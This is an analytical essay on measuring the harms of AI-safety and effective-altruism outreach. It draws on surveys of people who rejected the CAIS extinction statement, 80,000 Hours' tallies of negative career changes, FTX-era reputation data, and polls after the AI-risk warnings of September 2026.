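The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 called for the world to make preventing extinction from AI a priority, alongside comparable risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. It then surveyed another 1,101 people recruited online, and *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the explanations of 342 who disagreed. The second survey at least covers people who rejected the message, unlike interviews with those who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

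The most common reason, which 36% gave, was that other problems mattered more, while 23% said AI wouldn't cause extinction and 22% said it wasn't a threat yet. Some people gave more than one reason. About 9% thought humans would keep control of AI, and about 9% mentioned its benefits. Only 3%, or about ten people, dismissed the idea as science fiction. One reader found this surprising because effective altruists often worry about sounding like science fiction.

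Many of the people who gave the most common reason objected to comparing AI with other major threats. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Rethink Priorities therefore suggests that such comparisons "might provoke backlash", either because people care a lot about the other threats or because the comparisons aren't credible. But it warns that the data don't clearly show this happening. Someone can think AI is less dangerous than nuclear war and still consider it very dangerous, and several of those who disagreed wanted careful monitoring or regulation.

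A person who became more worried after reading the statement would still count as disagreeing with it if they ranked AI below pandemics. The survey didn't measure people's views beforehand or show any group a different statement, so it can't show whether the comparison reduced support. To test this directly, researchers could show some people a version with the comparison and others a version without it, then ask everyone how serious the risk is and which policies they support. Rethink Priorities proposes experiments like this.

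Without such an experiment, people can interpret the complaints in almost any way. Critics often named climate change as a more important problem, and one commenter thought that omitting it was probably the statement's biggest mistake because it made the statement seem right-wing. Another guessed that mentioning it would have annoyed both people on the right who dislike the subject and people on the left who would think the statement diminished it. A third pointed out that nobody knew the direction or size of the effect.

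Another commenter suspected that warnings about AI risk put people off because most of the messengers are "nerdy white men". David Moss, who wrote the analysis, replied that women supported a pause and regulation more than men did in the group's surveys. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, but women might have been even more supportive if the warnings had come from someone else.

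Rethink Priorities also cautions that people may not know why they disagree. They may react against the statement first and think of a reason when surveyed. If so, without the comparison to nuclear war, the same people might still disagree and give a different reason.

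## How 80,000 Hours and others have counted their own harm

Career changes show the effects of outreach more clearly than complaints do, since complaints rarely reveal how a message affected anyone. If an article persuades a doctor to leave medicine for AI policy, someone can look up the doctor's job a few years later and ask what they would have done otherwise. 80,000 Hours has collected such information about its readers for most of its history, and in 2018 it began counting the careers it had made worse.

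80,000 Hours' figures cover all of its advice, so some of the harm may be unrelated to AI. But AI safety and AI policy were among its top priorities in 2018, and since early 2025 it has focused its active effort on helping people make the arrival of human-level AI go well.

### How a career change gets its score

80,000 Hours' unit of impact is the *plan change*, a shift in someone's career plans that it attributes to its own work. In an early version of the method, 80,000 Hours (2014) asked 205 people whether engaging with it had caused them to change their plans significantly, and 66 said yes. Staff read each person's short description of their old and new plans, then decided which changes were big enough to count. They warned that this was a judgement call and open to bias. Answering yes also didn't show whether the new plan was better than the old one.

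By 2018 the method had more steps, which 80,000 Hours described in a long appendix to that year's review:

1. Readers fill in online surveys, and staff follow up with people they have advised. A person counts if they say that they shifted their plans because of 80,000 Hours and expect to do more good as a result.
2. Staff judge how likely the person was to make the change anyway, and how much more (or less) good they will do because of it.
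3. Staff put the change in a bucket worth 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, or the same number of negative points.
4. For the most valuable changes, staff talk to the person, write a case study, and usually ask donors and organisations in the field what the change is worth.
5. Staff revise the rating as they learn more. Someone who never follows through gets a lower one.

80,000 Hours might give one point for a person who joins Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income, ten for someone who starts graduate school aiming to work on AI safety, and 100 for someone who becomes an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI. It originally meant 100 points to equal, very roughly, $1 million to $10 million in donations.

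Judging what would have happened otherwise involves the most guesswork. It also raises the problem of shared blame again. If a person needed help from two groups to change careers, each group gets full credit for the benefit under this method, and each would get full blame for any harm.

Staff also deliberately underrated changes that hadn't yet led to anything concrete. This caution is sensible for benefits, but it would also make a harm look small until it had fully happened.

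### The five negative changes

By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had recorded five negative changes alongside more than 2,000 positive ones.

| Rating | Changes recorded, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 |
| 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 133 |
| 1 | 1,986 |
| −1 | 4 |
| −10 | 1 |

It listed the −10 under 2016 and the others under 2018. It gave no details because readers might have identified the people, and it acknowledged that it had probably missed other cases.

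The recorded negative changes add up to −14 points, about 0.2% of the size of the total for all changes, which was 5,981. The rows don't add up to that total, partly because a change that staff upgraded from 10 to 100 appears in both rows. On the original dollar scale, the recorded harm would be like losing $140,000 to $1.4 million in donations.

A single missed change rated −1,000 would be 71 times as bad as all five together. It would cut the total by a sixth, to 4,981, and six such changes would cancel it. 80,000 Hours also thought its buckets understated the biggest changes, and that a change rated 1,000 was worth about 2,000 points. If the same is true of harm, four missed cases would cancel everything it had recorded.

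We can learn almost nothing about harms that large from five cases. About 1% of the positive changes were rated 100 or more. If negative changes came in the same proportions, there would be only a 5% chance that any of the five was rated −100 or worse. This is the problem of heavy-tailed harm again. The organisation knew its benefits were heavy-tailed, since the one change rated 1,000 supplied about a sixth of its total.

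Ordinary harms would have to be much more common to matter as much. The five negative changes averaged 2.8 points each, as did the positive ones. If overlooked negative changes were the same size, 80,000 Hours would have to have missed about 210 of them for the harm to reach a tenth of the total.

### Why there were probably more than five

80,000 Hours' rules count a plan change only when someone expects to do more good because of it. People who regret a change don't qualify, and people who are doing harm without realising it won't report it. So a change is rated negative only if someone volunteers a complaint or staff decide that a satisfied person is mistaken.

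In 2018 staff also stopped carefully rating every response to the website surveys. They skimmed each one for changes that might be worth ten points, then looked more closely at a random sample of the rest to estimate how many were worth one point. This is an efficient way to count successes, but staff could easily have missed a brief complaint in a response outside the sample.

In the year it began counting harm, 80,000 Hours removed several prominent appeals for survey responses because they mostly produced low-rated changes. The number of people who filled in a survey fell from 6,680 to 3,909, or 0.24% of the site's 1.6 million unique visitors. If one visitor in 1,000 lost interest in a useful career because of something they read there, and each case counted as one point of harm, the total would be 1,600 points in a year when 80,000 Hours recorded a net gain of 1,713. Nobody knows the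 real rate, and too few visitors filled in a survey to estimate it.

In its main review for 2018, 80,000 Hours wrote that it could easily measure only the people its content attracted. It said its figures left out people it had put off effective altruism, and probably hadn't captured many of the negative plan changes either. Some of its outside advisers thought its promotion seemed "salesy" or its tone too credulous, though critics who worried that it was putting good people off generally couldn't name the content responsible.

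80,000 Hours nevertheless said it would be surprised if this harm offset much of its positive impact. That may well be right, but its evidence came largely from people who had stayed engaged with it. For example, several people had complained that it demoralised readers by recommending extremely competitive jobs. 80,000 Hours replied that survey respondents overwhelmingly found its content motivating, even though it had explicitly asked them for negative feedback. But readers who were demoralised had little reason to fill in a survey about how 80,000 Hours had helped their careers.

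80,000 Hours also turns away more people than it used to. It says it received 9,444 applications for career advice in 2024 and held 1,317 calls, so about six in seven applications didn't lead to a call. Most of the rejected applicants presumably weren't troubled by it. But if even 2% of them concluded that they had nothing to offer, that would be more than 150 people a year.

Even a perfect survey that rated people one at a time would miss some harms. 80,000 Hours pointed out that newcomers can set a field back even if each seems helpful in isolation, for instance by making the field harder to coordinate.

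### Checking the successes

The most useful outside check was on the benefits 80,000 Hours had claimed. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review. *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' public list of its errors, reports that when Cotra asked in more detail what they would have done without the organisation, some described a much smaller role for it than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the tracked changes by a factor of two.

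In 2019, 80,000 Hours concluded that it had been too ready to believe it caused lasting career changes, especially among people who already had ties to effective altruism and might have changed careers anyway. It called this the most important mistake it discovered that year. Five career changes that it had previously rated 100 or more failed to meet its new standard.

Halving the benefits raises the share of recorded harm only slightly, from 0.2% to 0.5%. Missed disasters matter more, because it would now take three changes rated −1,000, rather than six, to cancel the whole total. Cotra's finding isn't itself evidence of harm, because if someone would have gone into AI safety anyway, 80,000 Hours did less good than it thought but didn't make anything worse.

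80,000 Hours also found an error in its evaluation that is more relevant to harm. When it evaluated career changes it had sped up, it hadn't properly accounted for the skills, contacts and reputation people would have gained by waiting. Suppose an engineer joins a small safety group in 2018 instead of 2021. The group gains three years of work, but the engineer misses the chance to learn to manage a large team, and is half as useful for the following decade as they would have been otherwise. Staff might have recorded this as a success, and the engineer might have agreed.

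Cotra interviewed people whom 80,000 Hours considered its greatest successes, a method better suited to finding exaggerated benefits than harm. Only 217 people received one-on-one advice in 2018, so interviewing all of them would have been feasible. If none had reported harm, that would be good evidence that fewer than about 1.4% of advisees were harmed, at least in ways people notice in themselves.

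### Harms that came to light in other ways

In the clearest individual case on the mistakes page, an adviser on a call before 2019 was too relaxed about the risks of certain biology research. The person they advised published some of it to advance their career, and later regretted this because it might help lay the groundwork for dangerous technologies. 80,000 Hours disclosed the case in its review of 2021 and 2022, so it presumably wasn't one of the five cases from 2018.

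This case is hard to rate because the advice did almost no counterfactual harm if another laboratory was about to publish the same result, but −1,000 would greatly understate the harm if the research eventually helps someone start a pandemic. The case also shows how long a harm can take to surface, even when the person affected knows about it and is willing to say so.

Other mistakes may have affected more people, but less severely. Around 2017, 80,000 Hours put a form on its website for people interested in becoming specialists on China. The form invited them to "speak to us", but submissions went to a contractor, who didn't reply to people he chose not to advise. About 200 people had filled it in before staff noticed the problem in mid-2020. Some probably believed that 80,000 Hours had ignored their application, and it admitted that this could have discouraged them from getting involved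 in effective altruism. None of them would have appeared in its figures as a negative plan change, because they had no plan change to report.

Some people also acted on AI advice that 80,000 Hours later doubted. In early 2018, experts told 80,000 Hours that people should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so machine learning PhD programmes before pursuing AI safety research. Some people it had advised in 2017 were following a different recommendation. 80,000 Hours' career review came to suggest a top-ten programme instead, but the organisation was still unsure what to recommend, so it didn't tell those people to switch. It also noted that a machine learning degree would leave them with good alternatives. Following the earlier advice could be harmless or a serious waste of several years, depending on what those people did next.

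80,000 Hours also misled people about how much it prioritised AI. In early 2020, staff member Brenton Mayer informally polled several highly engaged members of the effective altruism community. They thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to other priorities for the long-term future, two to five times more highly than its staff did. They also overestimated, by about a factor of two, the share of the community's labour that 80,000 Hours wanted devoted to AI.

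The poll was small and measured a misunderstanding, not any harm that resulted from it. Someone might have left a good job in biosecurity because of it, which would be a clear case of outreach steering a person by mistake. But 80,000 Hours has since moved much closer to the position people wrongly attributed to it. If its current strategy is right, some people who misread it in 2019 may have made a better choice than those who understood it.

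In 2019, 80,000 Hours admitted that it had concentrated on plan changes and paid too little attention to its effects on the culture of effective altruism. Some of its outside advisers thought a few of these effects were negative. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible that its cultural effects would matter more in the long term than short-term plan changes, though they would be hard to measure. If they do matter more, the points system, including its negative points, may have measured the less important part of the organisation's impact.

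In October 2022, 80,000 Hours staff published *Request for input*, which invited members of the community to describe the organization's positive and negative influences on the movement over the previous two years. Staff said the request wasn't meant to be rigorous. In a reply, lincolnq wrote that the organization's career guide nudged people into a set of approved careers and discouraged them from everything else, and suspected that this had both good and bad effects. Anecdotes like this can help researchers decide what to measure, but they don't show which effect is larger.

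### Later reviews

When 80,000 Hours began counting negative changes, it also added a section to its impact survey on how it had made people's careers worse. The answers could have been a better source than staff judgement, but its later public summaries don't tally them.

In the summary of its November 2020 review, 80,000 Hours reported 12 new "top plan changes" and 188 "criteria-based" ones, the two measures that had replaced the points system. It subtracted one from the 12 because an old success no longer met its criteria, not because of harm. It also mentioned steps to limit the negative side effects of its work, but did not describe them there.

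The 2022 user survey by 80,000 Hours was better suited to finding harm than one of its earlier annual impact surveys. The 2022 invitation asked how 80,000 Hours had influenced people "for good and for bad", while the earlier appeal asked first whether it had helped them and only then where it had fallen short. Most organisations never hear again from people they reject, but 80,000 Hours staff also emailed the 2022 survey to people whose applications for advice they had rejected.

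But 80,000 Hours mostly advertised the survey through its own newsletter, podcast and social media, and sent it specifically to people it knew it had helped to find jobs. According to a summary of the results that 80,000 Hours prepared for the Centre for Effective Altruism, only 4% of respondents had no engagement with effective altruism. Anyone 80,000 Hours had driven away from the movement would probably be in that 4%. The summary reports which organisations and resources influenced people's careers, but not how many careers got worse.

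80,000 Hours (2023) began its summary of its work in 2021 and 2022 by reporting that podcast listening time had doubled since 2020 and the number of one-on-one calls had tripled. These growth figures can't show whether the work caused harm, since bad advice can hold people's attention as well as good advice can.

80,000 Hours stopped updating its mistakes page in early 2023. In a note at the top, it says it still learns from its mistakes internally and refers readers to its organisational reviews for its current public thinking. The next review, covering 2023 to mid-2025, is a limited substitute. 80,000 Hours considered not publishing one because it wasn't raising money, and settled on a minimal version without "opinionated reflections". It warned that the result was more positive than it would otherwise have been, partly because challenges are harder to write about clearly.

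The review reports that 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships, then found that they weren't attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted. But the main text contains no count of negative plan changes. The listed appendices cover the organisation's accounts, programme metrics, publications and several stories about people whose careers it had influenced. None has a title that suggests a record of harm.

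The five cases from 2018 are therefore still the most specific figure in these documents, but 80,000 Hours was much smaller then. It spent about $1.4 million in 2018 and $10.4 million in 2024. One video from its new AI channel reached 5.1 million views within months of its 2025 release. If the rate of harm had stayed the same, there would be many more cases by now, and some of the people involved would have found 80,000 Hours through channels that didn't exist when it designed its count.

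80,000 Hours is easy to criticise because it has published so much about its own harm, so it would be unfair to conclude that it has done more harm than organisations that publish nothing.

### Jobs at AI companies

A count of harm also depends on what the people counting consider harmful. The best example is the dispute over 80,000 Hours' job board, which has listed safety jobs at the companies building the most advanced AI.

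In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, publicly called on 80,000 Hours to stop listing jobs at OpenAI. Arnold argued that OpenAI had shown it couldn't be trusted, because it had failed to give its safety team the computing power it had promised and had used exit agreements to stop former employees from criticising it. He said newcomers might not know this and could assume that a job on the board was a good way to reduce risk. Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied that a listing wasn't an endorsement of the employer. Barnes said 80,000 Hours had already cut its OpenAI listings back to security roles and direct work on safety, which he still considered good opportunities.

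Someone who agreed with Arnold would have filled in the 2018 table differently. At the time, 80,000 Hours listed a move into AI strategy research at OpenAI as one of its examples of a change worth 100 points. It hoped its headhunters would become a major source of candidates for the safety and policy teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. But some of the experts McLean interviewed thought it was probably bad that these companies existed.

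If three of the 20 changes rated 100 were moves to an AI company, and a critic rated them −100 instead, the total would fall by 600 points, or about 10%, even though the facts about those careers were the same. That drop is more than 40 times the harm 80,000 Hours recorded.

The critic's rating isn't obviously right either, because a person can regret that a company exists and still want good people on its safety team. The value of the move depends largely on who else would have taken the job. If the company would have hired someone equally good, the main effect is the loss of whatever the person would have done elsewhere. If the safety team would otherwise have been weaker, the move might be very valuable. It might also do harm by making the company look more responsible than it is, though that harm is hard to attribute to any one employee.

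80,000 Hours could investigate some of this. It knows of 142 people who found jobs or other opportunities through its job board in 2024, and thinks the true number could be up to three times what it has tracked. It has also published a breakdown of placements by organisation from 2018 to 2024. It could ask everyone who went to an AI company what they work on now, what they turned down, and whether they have moved from safety to making models more capable. A high rate of such moves would support Arnold's side, while a low rate would resolve one of the main worries about the listings.

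### Surveys by other organisations

People may be more willing to criticise 80,000 Hours when another organisation runs the survey. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which about 2,200 people took, respondents could select factors that had had a negative impact on their involvement in effective altruism. 80,000 Hours was the second most common choice (9.6%), after personal contacts (13.2%). Most respondents (57.5%) selected none of the listed factors.

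That 9.6% is about 40 times the share of negative changes in 80,000 Hours' own table, but the two figures measure different things. Someone could become less involved in effective altruism because of 80,000 Hours and still have an excellent career, or become more involved and take a worse job. Respondents also didn't say how large the negative impact was, so minor and severe impacts count equally.

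Many of the same respondents probably benefited too. When Rethink Priorities asked people which factors had most helped them have a positive impact, 37.1% chose the 80,000 Hours website and 20.6% its podcast. Respondents could pick the same influence in both questions. Subtracting one question's percentages from the other's would be a mistake, because the questions had different subjects and people could choose at most three positive influences.

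Rethink Priorities suggested that well-known influences attract more praise and more criticism because more people have encountered them. This is probably part of the explanation, but 32.1% of respondents named the charity evaluator GiveWell as a positive influence and very few named it as a negative one, so fame alone doesn't account for the criticism of 80,000 Hours. Career advice may be riskier to give than donation advice, because someone who applies for 30 jobs in AI safety and gets none may lose a year and a lot of confidence, while someone who follows a poor donation tip loses some money.

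The survey also missed people who had left the movement. A separate question asked what had affected respondents' likelihood of staying. For each factor, fewer than 15% of those who had interacted with it said it had made them less likely to stay. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who had been strongly put off might no longer have been around to answer. The 9.6% figure may be too low for the same reason. If people on whom 80,000 Hours had a negative influence were only a fifth as likely as others to take the survey, the true share would be about 35%.

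80,000 Hours' latest review cites the 2024 EA Survey only for positive results. In that survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved in effective altruism, and 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good.

Open Philanthropy asked a better question in a 2020 survey, but its respondents were an unusually favourable group: more than 200 people who were doing or interested in work on the long-term future. For each of 34 organisations, publications and meeting places, they could say that it had helped them to have a positive impact or "hindered" them, either slightly, moderately or a lot. Open Philanthropy encouraged them to criticise even on a gut feeling, since people often think criticism needs stronger evidence than praise.

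This survey directly measures harm to someone's impact and the size of that harm, and the EA Survey did neither. But Open Philanthropy had selected the respondents because it expected them to do a lot of good, so people whose careers had gone wrong because of one of the 34 influences were unlikely to be invited. Open Philanthropy could also see who gave each answer, so anyone who hoped for a grant had a reason to be tactful about organisations it funded.

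Every influence had a positive overall score, though given who took part, any other result would have been alarming. The scoring also hid some of the harm, because Open Philanthropy averaged the ratings of anyone who gave an influence more than one, then added everyone's ratings together. If someone said that an influence had both slightly hindered them (−1) and helped them (+3), their answer added one point to its score.

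The results for OpenAI show how much the choice of judges can matter. Open Philanthropy gave some respondents' answers more weight than others'. OpenAI did much better with these weights than without them, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that it had increased their positive impact. They may have been right, but Arnold would presumably not have accepted them as neutral judges.

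Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scores on each of its measures, which show the influences people found most helpful. It was concerned that readers would think worse of the low-scoring organisations than the evidence justified, given the complicated way it had chosen respondents. That concern is reasonable, but it means the public can't see which influences hindered people most. Open Philanthropy offered to discuss sharing more data with people who needed it for their work, so a researcher studying harm could ask for the rest.

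## Surveys of reputation before and after public shocks

80,000 Hours could look up what happened to people who took its advice, but a movement's reputation also depends on people who never dealt with it. Surveys can measure whether those people have heard of a group (awareness), like it (favourability) and believe what it says (trust). Records of who joins, donates or leaves show whether attitudes affect behaviour.

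Looking at only awareness or only favourability can mislead. Suppose 2% of adults know of a group and 80% of those people like it. A scandal then makes another 2% aware of it, and half of them like it. Favourability falls from 80% to 65%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

The best-measured shock to a movement close to AI safety is the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was an effective altruist whom 80,000 Hours had promoted. Survey data on the collapse show how a large shock affects reputation and how easily surveys could miss a smaller one, although the collapse wasn't a result of outreach.

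### What the public noticed about FTX

Most Americans had no opinion of EA that the scandal could damage. In 2023 the polling firm YouGov reported that 22% were familiar with it, but *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* (2023) argues that this is almost certainly wrong. In an October 2023 survey of about 1,300 people, roughly 16% claimed to have heard of EA. Checking whether they knew what it meant lowered the estimate to 3%, or to about 1% by a stricter standard. Over 12% also claimed to have heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. Awareness had not risen dramatically since May 2022, despite the scandal.

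*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) found that among the few people who knew of EA, attitudes toward it stayed positive after the collapse and may have improved. About 99% of them didn't mention FTX. Those who also knew of FTX rated EA about 1.5 standard deviations lower, though this estimate is very uncertain.

That gap was still there more than two years after the collapse. In early 2025 Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults and found that 65–70% of those who actually knew of EA felt positive about it, while 20–28% felt negative. Among those who passed the stricter test of awareness, people who had also heard of FTX rated EA 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 for those who hadn't. FTX may well have caused some of this difference. But people who follow financial news might have liked EA less anyway, and nobody measured the same people's views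 before the collapse.

Even a survey this large provides little evidence about changes in favourability. If 1% of 5,600 people know of EA, that is only 56 people, and the margin of error on their approval is about 12 points. The margin for a change between two such surveys is about 17 points, so EA could lose a sixth of its admirers and the second survey might not provide good evidence of the loss.

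In the same survey, Rethink Priorities showed a short description of EA to people who hadn't heard of it, and 57% responded positively and 7% negatively. Responses were slightly less positive than in the previous wave, in mid-2024, with the largest drops among Republicans, older people and those with less education. EA's reputation can't easily explain this change, since these people hadn't heard of EA. A similar drop among people who had heard of it might therefore come from a general change in mood rather than from anything the movement had done.

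The results for students looked much like those for the public. In a survey conducted between November 2022 and February 2023, 13 of the 233 students who had encountered EA (5.6%) mentioned FTX or its founder when explaining what EA meant or where they had heard of it. A commenter objected that a student whose opinion of EA had fallen because of FTX might answer both questions without mentioning FTX, and suggested asking directly about concerns or negative opinions. Direct questions would have tested reputational damage better, since the ones used mostly measured whether FTX came to mind.

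### What happened inside the movement

Effective altruists reacted much more strongly. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports answers from 1,312 members in December 2022. On average, they rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being before FTX collapsed. Of the 951 who gave both ratings, 43% rated their current satisfaction lower, 53% rated it the same and 4% rated it higher.

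Answers to other questions showed more damage than that half-point fall suggests, with 31% of respondents saying they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders and 38% saying they were less likely to associate themselves with EA publicly. But only 25% said the collapse had given them concerns about EA's principles or philosophy, and large majorities still tended to trust 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

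The estimate of a half-point fall relies on people's memories. *EA Survey 2022* compares ratings that people gave at the time, which averaged 7.26 in 2020 and 6.95 among those who answered after the collapse, a fall of about 0.3. But the most engaged members tend to answer EA surveys early, so those who answered after the collapse may have been less satisfied to begin with.

Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on community health survey results*, found further evidence that memory is unreliable here. They surveyed 398 members at the end of 2023. Respondents they could match to the earlier survey remembered their satisfaction shortly after the collapse as 6.9, but had rated it 7.4 at the time. Moss and colleagues suggest that these respondents may have been remembering a slightly later period, when more details of the scandal were known.

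The definition of reputational damage requires that it last, and satisfaction had not recovered by the follow-up. It averaged 6.77, slightly below the 6.99 recorded soon after the collapse. FTX wasn't necessarily the reason it stayed low. Of the people who gave reasons for dissatisfaction, 13% named FTX as a very important one, while 22% named the way the movement chose its priorities.

A commenter on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* later compiled records of people's behavior and saw "a clear and sizable deterioration". The EA newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month from June 2020 until the collapse, then lost 153 a month until September 2023. New pledges to Giving What We Can fell by about 70% in 2023.

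These numbers are more alarming than the attitude surveys, but reputation probably explains only part of them. FTX's charitable foundation had stopped giving money, which may have left less for recruitment. A popular book on EA's ideas had also received unusual publicity in the months before the collapse, and other controversies about the movement followed in early 2023. By contrast, 80,000 Hours' figures didn't show a large effect.

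### Whether the damage reached AI safety

The surveys suggest that the damage was mainly to the EA name. Members who gave more priority to existential risks, including AI, expressed less concern about the collapse and more trust in EA's main organisations. By the end of 2023, 31% of members in the follow-up said they had stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas, and about 6% said they had permanently stopped promoting them.

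According to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, fundraisers similarly reported that a couple of significant donors became more cautious about paying for EA movement-building. Its best guess is that fundraising for specific causes was almost unaffected, and one organisation saw more interest, possibly because donors cared more about the long-term future. This evidence is anecdotal. It also excludes the largest financial effect, the loss of FTX's own donations, and losing a major funder can badly damage a field even if its reputation is unharmed.

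Pew recorded a sharp rise in public concern about AI in the year after the scandal, so the scandal didn't stop people from worrying about AI. But that rise could have hidden a small loss of credibility for AI safety advocates.

In the follow-up survey, 16% of those who gave reasons for dissatisfaction with EA said that too much focus on AI, existential risk or the long-term future was a very important one, nearly as many as named scandals of any kind (18%). AI safety may therefore be losing some goodwill among effective altruists who wanted the movement to work on something else. They might still respect the field, so this is as much a dispute over priorities as reputational damage.

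### Members' own reputations

Two years before the collapse, the 2020 EA Survey asked members whether believing or acting on EA's ideas had changed how people outside the movement saw them.

| Effect on personal reputation | Share of 994 respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| A mix of benefits and costs | 31% |
| Mostly positive | 20% |
| Mostly negative | 5% |

In this table, about 36% of respondents reported at least some harm to their reputation, while 51% reported at least some benefit. Those who said the effect was mostly positive outnumbered those who said it was mostly negative by more than four to one.

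Survivorship bias may hide the worst harms. Members who remained could also miss some harms, because nobody tells researchers that writing about existential risk lost them a conference invitation. One reader of the results made this point, and David Moss, who works on the survey, replied that people often have a good sense of how others see them, particularly across many interactions. That is reasonable for friends and colleagues, but less so for hiring committees.

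The question also covered all of EA, from malaria charities to AI. Respondents could include both an engineer who annoyed colleagues by talking about extinction and a donor who impressed relatives by giving to the poor. To learn about AI safety outreach, researchers would need to separate respondents by the cause they promoted and ask them again after FTX's collapse.

### The warnings of September 2026

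A more recent shock came from warnings about AI itself. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Sunil (2026) covered the resignation the next day in *Anthropic researcher quits, says AI firms are ‘gambling with our lives’*. Within days, a senior safety researcher at one of the largest AI companies publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

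Pollsters surveyed Americans repeatedly over the following weeks, and careless comparisons of the results can seem to show either a surge of fear or a backlash.

In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. In a Politico poll on 13–15 September 2026, 63% said there was at least a moderate risk of this, as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported. The polls used different wording, so the ten-point difference may not reflect a rise in concern. Someone can see a moderate risk of a disaster without thinking it likely.

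The apparent backlash is just as misleading, because the polls offered different options. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue it. About two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, but it offered four options, and 47% chose slowing down. Many of those people might have chosen a pause if the only alternative had been to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

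Quinnipiac repeated one question from March 2026, about whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, which Quinnipiac described as "little changed". This is decent evidence against a large shift in either direction over those six months. It doesn't isolate the effect of the warnings, because other AI news came out in the same period, including the Hugging Face incident. The question is also about daily life, and someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

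Reuters's 22 September story *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) is consistent with Quinnipiac's result, because anxiety would reach a new high every year even if it rose by only one point a year.

Labow reported that 64% of adults in late September thought AI was developing too fast, but a single poll can't show whether concern had changed. It can still put an upper limit on how much damage a warning could have done. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Sampling error aside, the warnings can't have turned more than 14% of Americans against that policy, because everyone else still supported it. The true figure is probably far lower, since some of the 14% presumably never supported it.

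Backlash might instead appear as polarisation, if one party came to see AI risk as the other party's cause. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, and a partisan gap already exists. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and 58% of Harris's voters and 44% of Trump's wanted a pause. In Labow's figures, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. But similar shares of both parties thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. To tell whether warnings are widening the gap, pollsters would have to repeat these questions and check whether concern fell among Republicans but not Democrats after the warnings.

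### Opinions of the people giving the warnings

None of these figures directly measures the reputation of AI safety advocates, because someone can fear AI and still dislike the people who warn about it. The Politico poll came closer by asking about AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity. About half of respondents thought these leaders believed their warnings, while 26% thought the statements were marketing meant to make AI products seem powerful or important.

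That 26% is a substantial minority, and it may include people who would be easier to persuade if the warnings came from someone else. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many Americans apparently think these executives are sincere about the danger but don't trust them in general, so safety groups that quote them may lose some credibility, as the July focus groups suggested. Neither poll shows how people feel about independent safety groups, which don't sell AI products and so have no obvious reason to advertise them.

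A survey could measure reputational damage directly by asking people for their opinion of several named safety groups, including an invented one to identify people who claim to know every group. The same people would answer again after the next major warning. If favourability fell only for the real groups, and only among people who had heard the warning, this would be good evidence that the warning had damaged the groups' reputations. The evidence would be stronger if ratings were still lower a year later.

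### Threats and violence

Violence would be an even more serious test of the movement's reputation. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its offices after a reported threat that the press linked to AI-risk activism. Sam Altman's home was later firebombed.

National polls on AI show no obvious effect from the lockdown, and concern in Pew's surveys stayed about the same. But this is poor evidence that the threat did no damage, because someone could be horrified by it and remain just as worried about AI. Some people might have become more worried if the threat led them to think about the technology for the first time.

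Most people also may not have heard of the threat. If one adult in ten heard about it, and each of them lowered their opinion of AI safety groups by a full point out of ten, the national average would fall by only 0.1, which an ordinary poll of 1,000 people couldn't reliably detect. The pattern was the same on a larger scale after FTX, which had little visible effect on the public's view of EA as a whole, but people who knew of both FTX and EA rated EA much lower. Pollsters who want to know whether violence has damaged the movement should therefore ask people whether they have heard of the attack and who they think was responsible. They should ask separately about peaceful groups, to see whether the attack affected their reputation too. Experiments on the radical flank effect can test that more directly.

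### Officials and engineers

A legislator's adviser is much more likely than a typical voter to know who funds a safety group, and so to connect the group with a funder's scandal. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* mentions claims that people who work in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX, though one contributor guessed that effective altruists in policy were overestimating how much outsiders cared. Others in the movement say friendly organisations have declined to associate with them publicly because of the EA name. These accounts are anecdotal, but they concern the people whose opinions might matter most, and the national surveys can't rule them out.

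In 2023, a commenter asked whether anyone had studied views of EA in the Bay Area technology industry, among machine learning researchers or among academics at leading universities. The commenter suspected that these groups, which know of EA but don't belong to it, might view it more negatively than either its members or the public do. One of the people behind the compilation knew of no plans for such a study but thought it would be useful, partly because people disagreed about how AI safety projects should present themselves to AI researchers.

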